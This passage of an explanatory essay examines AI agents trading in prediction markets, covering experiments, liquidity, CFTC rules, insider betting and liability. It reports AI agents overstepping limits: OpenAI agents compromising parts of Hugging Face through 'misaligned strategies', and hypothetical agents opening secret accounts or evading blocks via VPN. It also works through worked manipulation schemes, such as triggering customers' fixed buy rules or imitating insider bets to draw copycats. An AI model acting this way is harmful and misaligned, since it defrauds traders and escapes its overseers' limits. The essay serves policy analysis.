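Galanis also varied the number of rounds, the starting price, whether traders could post public comments, and whether they were told to maximise profit in the current round or over the whole market. None of these changes reliably made prices more accurate, although the starting price did matter in some of the worst very hard markets. A further 1,728 markets tested whether reading a summary of the earlier results would help traders. It didn't, and traders who read it concealed more in their public comments.

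Across the January teams, greater capability prevented some disastrous prices but did not improve the median market. More capable traders earned more, but traders in more capable groups earned less. The average trader lost £46, although traders could have made an average profit of £25 at the market maker's expense if they had traded as the theory predicts.

These are small, artificial markets, and newer models might do better. But an operator who controlled all three traders could get the answer without a market by putting their three signals in one prompt. It could also combine many AIs in a simulated market. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes artificial prediction markets in which programs trade only with one another and their budgets depend on how accurate they were in training. A public market has a clearer advantage when the AIs work for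 rival companies that refuse to share their data. Banning all of those AIs from trading would keep some of that information out of the price, unless people at the companies traded on it.

### Cheap traders for neglected questions

A more ambitious case for AI trading is that it could make markets useful on questions that people ignore. Astral Codex Ten argues that the biggest barrier to better markets is a lack of liquidity, since few good forecasters will leave their jobs to study a question when little money is bet on it. If AI makes forecasting almost free, hundreds of AIs could bet on each question, and the public could add their own questions.

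Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, uses "info finance" to mean the broader idea of designing financial incentives to bring out information that people want. Asterisk quotes him describing Polymarket as a betting site for people who bet and a news site for people who only read the charts.

Suppose a sponsor opens a market at 50 cents with Hanson's formula and b = 100, and the true chance is 60%. A trader who corrects the price can expect to make $2.01. That wouldn't cover the $8 that Astral Codex Ten's author paid for an AI forecast. The sponsor would have to raise b to about 400 to make an $8 forecast worthwhile, and could then lose up to $277. If an AI can produce the forecast for 10 cents, b = 5 is enough, and the sponsor could lose at most $3.47.

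The sponsor could also buy the forecast and publish it, which would be simpler. A market is more useful if the sponsor doesn't know whom to ask, because it pays anyone who improves the price.

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, proposes using AI to bet on behalf of people who don't want to bet themselves. He avoids prediction markets because many are thinly traded and because simple bets rarely capture the complicated questions he writes about. He also worries that having money at stake would make him cling to his opinions. He would have a language model read his writing, listen to his podcast appearances, place hundreds of tiny bets for him and update them as his views change. If millions of people did this, there could be active markets on thousands of questions. Ball calls the idea a sketch and says someone might use a language model to manipulate these markets.

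Tiny bets would also limit each person's stake in an outcome, but a million accounts wouldn't necessarily contain a million opinions. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) simulates markets with ten AI traders and finds that they tend to be all right or all wrong together. The standard formula for the effective number of independent forecasters is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

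where N is the number of traders and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.5, ten traders are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and a million are worth only two. Ball's version might do better than this if the bets really reflected each person's views, and not the model's own guess about the event.

### How useful are today's markets?

If the public gains little from prediction markets now, it loses less by keeping AI out of them. The essay in Asterisk examines about 194,000 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket and classifies only 6,797 as potentially useful. Many of these repeat what other sources offer. For example, 85% of the volume in markets that help readers interpret economic and other news is on US interest rates, which professional forecasts and futures prices already cover.

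More trading doesn't always bring more accuracy, either. Asterisk found that higher-volume markets were more accurate if they lasted at least 90 days, but found no significant relationship between volume and accuracy in shorter markets, which made up about three quarters of the sample. The useful markets have not become more accurate since early 2025. This weakens the argument that AI traders would help simply by adding volume, though well-informed AIs might help more than the people who trade today.

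The essay does find some value. It praises markets on wars and other risks, which the media increasingly cite, and those on tariffs. Its main complaint is that few people use the forecasts, and more accurate prices wouldn't fix that. (Its author's company sells AI forecasts, so he stands to gain if readers give up on markets.)

It also excludes weather markets as never useful, which looks too harsh. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026) reports that Kalshi prices outperformed public forecasts in nearly every city it examined. Galanis cites research in which Kalshi's forecasts of US inflation and economic growth were at least comparable to professional forecasts.

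*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) argues more generally for real money, because a statistical model can contain a hidden bad assumption, whereas traders constantly test a price by risking their own money. During the 2024 US election, one model's estimate for Trump drifted up for two weeks and then back down, and no market's price did the same. But if an AI publishes its forecast, people can test it in the same way, by betting against it when they think it is wrong.

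### Asking the question one means

An AI adviser with no money at stake may be more useful than a market. A market contract needs wording that settles who gets paid, and traders look for gaps between that wording and what readers think it means. Astral Codex Ten points out that a person can instead ask an AI the question they care about.

The difference matters most for decisions. Suppose Democrats want to know whether Gavin Newsom or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would be the stronger presidential candidate. A market could price each one's chance of winning if nominated. But the party might be more likely to nominate Ocasio-Cortez during an economic crisis, when voters would be turning against the Republicans anyway. Her price could then be 90 cents and Newsom's 50, even if he would do better in any given situation. An AI can try to separate the effect of the candidate from that of the crisis.

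Nobody can fully check an AI's forecast of how each candidate would do as the nominee, because only one of them can be nominated. A user has to trust that an AI with a good record on questions that can be scored is also good at this one. Astral Codex Ten therefore expects markets to remain useful as a common reference when AIs disagree or their makers are biased, since people can see which AI profits from trading against the others. Scored tournaments could do much of this too, but their organisers choose the questions, while anyone with a market account can trade against a price they think is wrong.

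### If one company abstains

A company that keeps its AI out of the market leaves the profit to rivals. The price loses more accuracy if the company's AI is far ahead of theirs than if it is only slightly ahead.

Suppose the price is 50 cents in the market with b = 10,000, and only one company's AI knows that the true chance is 65%. The best rival AI believes it is 60%. If the better AI trades first and moves the price to 65 cents, it can expect to make $457. If its company abstains, the rival moves the price to 60 cents and can expect to make $404. By abstaining, the company gives up $457 in expected profit, most of which goes to the rival, but the public price is only five cents less accurate.

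A large AI developer would give up little by not trading in prediction markets, since the plausible profits run from a few thousand to a few million dollars a year. A start-up that depends on trading income could have to close. The pressure to trade is greater in financial markets. Galanis cites a study in which hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned abnormal returns 2 to 4 percentage points a year higher than those of other funds. On a $1 billion fund, that would be $20 million to $40 million a year, though the funds that adopted AI may also have differed from the others in other ways.

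A developer's restraint also doesn't stop its customers from using its AI systems to trade. In May 2026 the trading platform Robinhood announced that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts to automate trading.

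## What do exchanges, regulators and AI developers restrict today?

By December 2026, Americans could let software trade prediction market contracts for them through ordinary investing apps. The rules for this trading come mostly from brokers, exchanges and market regulators, who want to protect customers and prevent price manipulation. These rules generally assume that a person or a firm makes the decisions in each account, but a few would still limit an AI's influence.

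### What Public's customers approve

On 23 September, the New York investing app Public announced that its customers could use AI agents to trade Kalshi contracts. *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the app's AI turns a customer's request into fixed rules and displays them as a visual plan. The rules can send an alert when the odds change, or buy and sell automatically. Once the customer approves the plan, it runs as ordinary code and can't trade outside the conditions they chose. Kalshi supplies the contracts and handles the trades.

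Suppose a customer approves a rule to buy 100 "yes" shares on an interest rate cut if the price falls below 40 cents. The code will buy even if the price fell because of a very high inflation figure. An AI that could reconsider would probably trade better. But because the AI makes no decisions after the customer approves the plan, it can't use the account to prop up a price or look for a small market whose outcome it could change. The AI is therefore more like an adviser than a trader. The agents that Robinhood's customers connect to their accounts may have much more freedom, depending on how each customer sets them up.

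Public's approval step protects customers from trades they didn't intend, but it doesn't protect the price from manipulation, and fixed rules can make manipulation profitable. Suppose 50 customers have each approved a rule to buy 100 "yes" shares on candidate A once the price reaches 60 cents. In the market with b = 10,000, someone else's AI pays $2,231 to move the price from 50 to 60 cents. This triggers the 50 rules, and the customers buy 5,000 shares, which pushes the price to 71 cents. The AI then sells its 4,055 shares for about $2,710 and keeps a profit of $478 (before fees), whoever wins the election. The customers have paid an average of 66 cents for shares that now trade at 62, and every purchase followed a rule they had approved. The AI would have to guess which prices trigger the rules, but it could start with round numbers.

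Customers can also have their agents use Kalshi's prices as a signal for the rest of their portfolios. For example, an agent might sell airline shares when a contract on an oil shortage passes 70 cents, so moving that contract's price could set off trades in the stock market.

### Who has authority over Kalshi

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a US agency that mainly oversees futures and similar contracts, claims exclusive authority over exchanges like Kalshi. *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), the CFTC's June proposal for new rules, explains the legal basis for this claim. Federal law puts the agency in charge of swaps, which include contracts whose payment depends on an event with a potential financial, economic or commercial consequence. An exchange that offers such contracts to the general public must register with the agency and follow its rules.

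The CFTC registered its first prediction market in 2004, but the business stayed small for a long time. In 2025, trading on registered prediction markets exceeded $25 billion. The futures markets the agency also regulates had a notional value of around $31 trillion.

Many states dispute the CFTC's claim, arguing that the exchanges run illegal gambling businesses, let minors take part and avoid state taxes. Courts have disagreed with one another, and the Supreme Court may take up the question, according to The Block's *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026). Tupikova's *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition* (2026) reports that in October the CFTC excluded licensed sportsbooks from the definition of a swap and proposed adding event contracts to it.

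The dispute is mostly about sports betting, but it also affects who could restrict AI traders. The CFTC holds that federal law overrides any state law regulating transactions on a registered exchange. If the courts agree, a state probably couldn't keep AI accounts off Kalshi, and the decision would rest with the CFTC and Congress.

### Contracts that exchanges may not offer

Federal law lets the CFTC block a contract that involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or an illegal activity, if the agency finds it contrary to the public interest. The June proposal listed factors for making this decision, including how much useful information the price provides, how the contract might threaten the market's integrity, and whether the exchange can police it.

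The agency approved the final rule on 4 December, to take effect 60 days later. The Block reports that the rule will limit contracts related to terrorism, assassination, war and gaming. It defines gaming as the game itself, such as a sports match, rather than the act of betting. The June proposal included separate factors for deciding which sports contracts to allow.

This is probably the CFTC rule closest to a safety limit on a trader's stake. If an exchange can't list a contract on an assassination, no one can hold 100,000 shares in it, and a sponsor can't use it to offer an anonymous bounty. Because the rule applies to the contract rather than the trader, it works even if no one knows which accounts belong to an AI.

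The weakness of this approach is that many events outside the listed categories are easy to influence. The June proposal describes its test for whether a contract involves a listed activity as "event-focused". If that means the agency looks only at the event named in the contract, then a contract on how many acres burn in a wildfire might not count as involving a listed activity, even though an arsonist could determine the outcome. A contract on the length of a press briefing clearly would not count.

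Registered exchanges must also list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation. How far this protects against AI depends on whose abilities the exchange considers when it assesses a contract. An AI agent that can send thousands of messages might be able to influence a contract that no ordinary customer could.

### Traders who know too much or can affect the result

On 25 February 2026, Kalshi announced penalties or other action against two customers over their use of confidential information. JD Supra's *Prediction Market Surveillance* explains that registered exchanges have their own duty to act against misconduct by their customers, but none had publicly done so over an event contract before this.

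The CFTC issued an advisory about such trading on the same day. According to Gibson Dunn's *The CFTC Advises Prediction Market Users* (2026), a trade can break exchange rules or federal law if the trader has direct or indirect influence over the outcome, or if the trader has confidential information and breaches a duty of trust, such as an employee's duty to their employer. In March, David Miller, the agency's enforcement director, made insider trading on prediction markets one of his five priorities, and Greenberg Traurig's *Prediction Markets* reports that his division is also looking for fraud and manipulation there.

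The rule covering the first situation resembles a designer's ban on an AI trading on questions it could affect. Read strictly, the rule would cover a great many events, because an agent with email and a web browser has at least a little indirect influence over them. But it applies to the trader, which in practice means the account owner, who may not know what the agent has been doing.

The duty of trust is just as hard to apply to an AI. Companies give AI systems access to contracts, unpublished results and private messages. If an AI reads in one customer's files that a product will be late, then uses this when it trades for another customer, the second customer may not know where the information came from, and the AI has no employer whose trust it could breach. A human insider can lose their job. OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential company information to trade on prediction markets,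 according to Ifrah Law's *CFTC Plants the Flag on Regulating Prediction Markets*.

### Bets on military secrets

The most serious suspected insider trading has involved bets on wars. Ifrah Law describes a Polymarket user who made more than $500,000 by betting that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would be out of power, shortly before an air strike killed him on 28 February 2026. The user might have had leaked information, made a good guess or been lucky, and one successful bet isn't enough to tell which.

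A larger pattern is harder to explain by luck. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) describes an analysis in which the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a nonprofit research group, searched all of Polymarket's settled markets up to 5 May for bets of at least $2,500 at odds of 35% or less. The group identified 566 suspicious accounts. Typically, someone opened a new account, won a long-shot bet, withdrew the money and disappeared. The 152 accounts that had bet on military events won 97.2% of the time on average and made about $8 million in total.

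If prices of 35 cents or less were roughly accurate, honest traders would win at most about a third of such bets. But the 97.2% figure would be much less surprising if the researchers chose accounts partly because they had won. The group claims that these traders may have used inside information. Landymore also reports that authorities have made arrests over government and military insider trading on prediction markets, which is firmer evidence that such trading happens.

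Other traders, apparently including bots, watch for these bets and copy them. Hours before the US began bombing Iran, one of the suspicious accounts bet on military action, and two copycats followed with bets of $200,000 and $100,000.

This gives an AI a cheap way to move a price, because it could imitate an insider. It would open a new account, put $2,500 on an unlikely military strike and wait for others to follow. At 35 cents, $2,500 buys about 7,100 shares, and the AI can't lose more than it paid. If the bet attracted even a tenth of the $300,000 that followed the one on Iran, the copycats would spend twelve times as much as the AI did. The price might then frighten people who had never heard of the original bet. (The copycats in the Iran case may have had other reasons to expect a strike, so this is only a guess at how strong the effect would be.)

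An honest AI with no confidential information could also scan every market for suspicious bets and copy them within seconds. This copying would probably make prices more accurate, but it would also spread any secrets behind the bets faster. The Collective warns that the suspicious bets may already be exposing military plans.

### Catching suspicious trades

Polymarket's cryptocurrency exchange operates offshore without a US licence. Its site is blocked in the US, but users can easily evade the block with a virtual private network, which hides their location. *The US is betting on AI to catch insider trading* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports that the CFTC is looking for Americans who trade there this way. Michael Selig, the agency's chair, said it feeds trading data into AI tools that help it decide where to investigate and when to subpoena a trader. *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To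 Police Markets* (Corso, 2026) reports that he was still describing the agency's work on AI to police markets in October.

Such tools could be quite good at spotting accounts that run on the same AI model. A hundred of these accounts may buy the same contracts at nearly the same time, and software can find that pattern more easily than a person could. But the pattern wouldn't prove that anyone had coordinated the accounts, since people who copy a famous trader also buy together. Small bets spread across many markets would be harder to spot, and trading data doesn't include an AI's emails.

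The agency also has to watch other markets. Selig told a congressional hearing in April that it would find anyone who committed fraud, manipulation or insider trading. FIA's *CFTC chief defends oversight Congress presses insider trading risks* cites media reports that the agency was then investigating lucrative oil futures trades placed shortly before President Trump changed policy on Iran. Lawmakers asked whether the agency was equipped to police the newer markets too.

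### Who is behind an account

A cap on one AI's holdings works only if someone can tell which accounts the AI controls. US exchanges will soon have to collect identity data on people who trade event contracts, under a rule the CFTC finalised in November (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). The data the agency originally proposed to require included each customer's name, address, email, phone number, occupation and employer, and the names of any guarantors, according to Seward & Kissel's *CFTC Publishes Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Prediction Markets*. The exchange would keep this information for at least five years after the contract ended.

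The new reporting system starts on 29 January 2027. National Law Review's *CFTC Finalizes Event-Contract Data Reporting Rule* notes that some requirements do not take effect until at least 26 July, and others not until a year after publication.

With these details, an exchange could notice that ten accounts share an address or an employer and treat them as one trader. This would stop someone from splitting a large position among accounts in their employees' names. But strangers who rented the same model would still look unconnected.

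Some traders now deal directly with a clearinghouse, the institution that holds the money behind each contract and pays the winners. A proposal from 3 December would require them to trade through a registered broker or similar firm, which would be responsible for signing them up and explaining the risks. Coin Insider's *CFTC Proposes Marketing and Trading Incentive Rules* reports that these traders would also have to deposit enough to cover their largest possible loss.

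The deposit requirement would keep an AI from betting with borrowed money, at least on the exchange. But like any dollar limit, it would do little to restrict the AI's stake in the outcome when shares are cheap, because a small sum buys many of them.

The same proposal would tighten the standards for rewards that exchanges offer to active customers, partly because rewards for heavy trading can encourage manipulation. An AI could easily collect such rewards by trading back and forth between two accounts all day, which would also make the market look much busier than it is.

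US law could make it difficult for an exchange to refuse AI customers altogether. Registered exchanges have to give traders competitive, open, fair and impartial access, and the CFTC published an interpretation of this duty in November, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Issues Interpretation on Impartial Access Requirements for Contract Markets* (2026). It isn't clear whether a ban on AI accounts would count as impartial. A position limit that applied to every customer would probably be easier to defend.

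The models in *Prediction Arena* traded on both Kalshi and Polymarket, so neither exchange is closed to AI. Polymarket accounts are pseudonymous and trades have no size limit, so an AI could build a large position there without anyone knowing it was an AI.

### Who answers for the AI's trades

When a person tells an agent to push up a price, the instruction is good evidence of the person's intent. Responsibility is much harder to assign if the person asked only for a profit and the agent worked out on its own that manipulation would be profitable. Fraud cases usually depend on showing that someone acted knowingly or recklessly. A prosecutor might argue that leaving the agent unsupervised was reckless, but the argument would be weaker if the agent had traded normally for a year.

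Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill in Congress that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October. Under the bill, companies that build or run AI agents could face civil and criminal liability if the agents hack something. It could therefore apply if an agent broke into a database to change how a contract resolved. It would do little about an agent that influenced a price by placing ordinary orders, because that involves no hacking.

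Contracts, however, are moving responsibility from developers to customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest AI providers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. A customer who has to pay for a bad trade has a good reason to set strict limits on the AI. But only the developer can retrain the model, and terms like these give it less reason to do so.

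The CFTC may eventually write rules for AI traders. *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair* reports that the chair, Selig, expects AI used for trading and financial advice to need guardrails, though he doesn't want to stifle innovation. Firms have already met the agency about building AI models into trading advice software and exchanges. On 28 October, Selig promised a "grounded" approach to AI agents in finance and asked the industry for suggestions, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*. Until the agency proposes specific rules, it's hard to know whether they would limit how much an AI can trade or only require firms to supervise it.

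### What a developer's rule would have to cover

AI developers can also restrict trading through how they train their models. The obvious rule is that a model should not acquire money or influence beyond what its task requires. A model that followed this rule would not secretly open a Polymarket account while summarising someone's email. But if a customer asked it to trade profitably, making money would be the task, and the rule would permit the account to grow as large as the market allowed.

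Influence over prices would be even harder to cover this way, since honest buying also raises a price. The rule would have to set numerical limits on how far the model may move a price or how many shares it may hold, and customers could not be allowed to override them. A model that runs in many separate accounts would also need a way to track what its other copies had bought.

Even a precise rule helps only if the model follows it under pressure. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dickinson Wright quotes OpenAI's explanation that models resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". Beating a market is also hard, and an agent that can't do it by forecasting may look for another way to make the trade profitable.

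An agent that broke its developer's rules could choose the exchange with the fewest rules. National blocks on Polymarket wouldn't stop an agent with access to a virtual private network and a way to pay.
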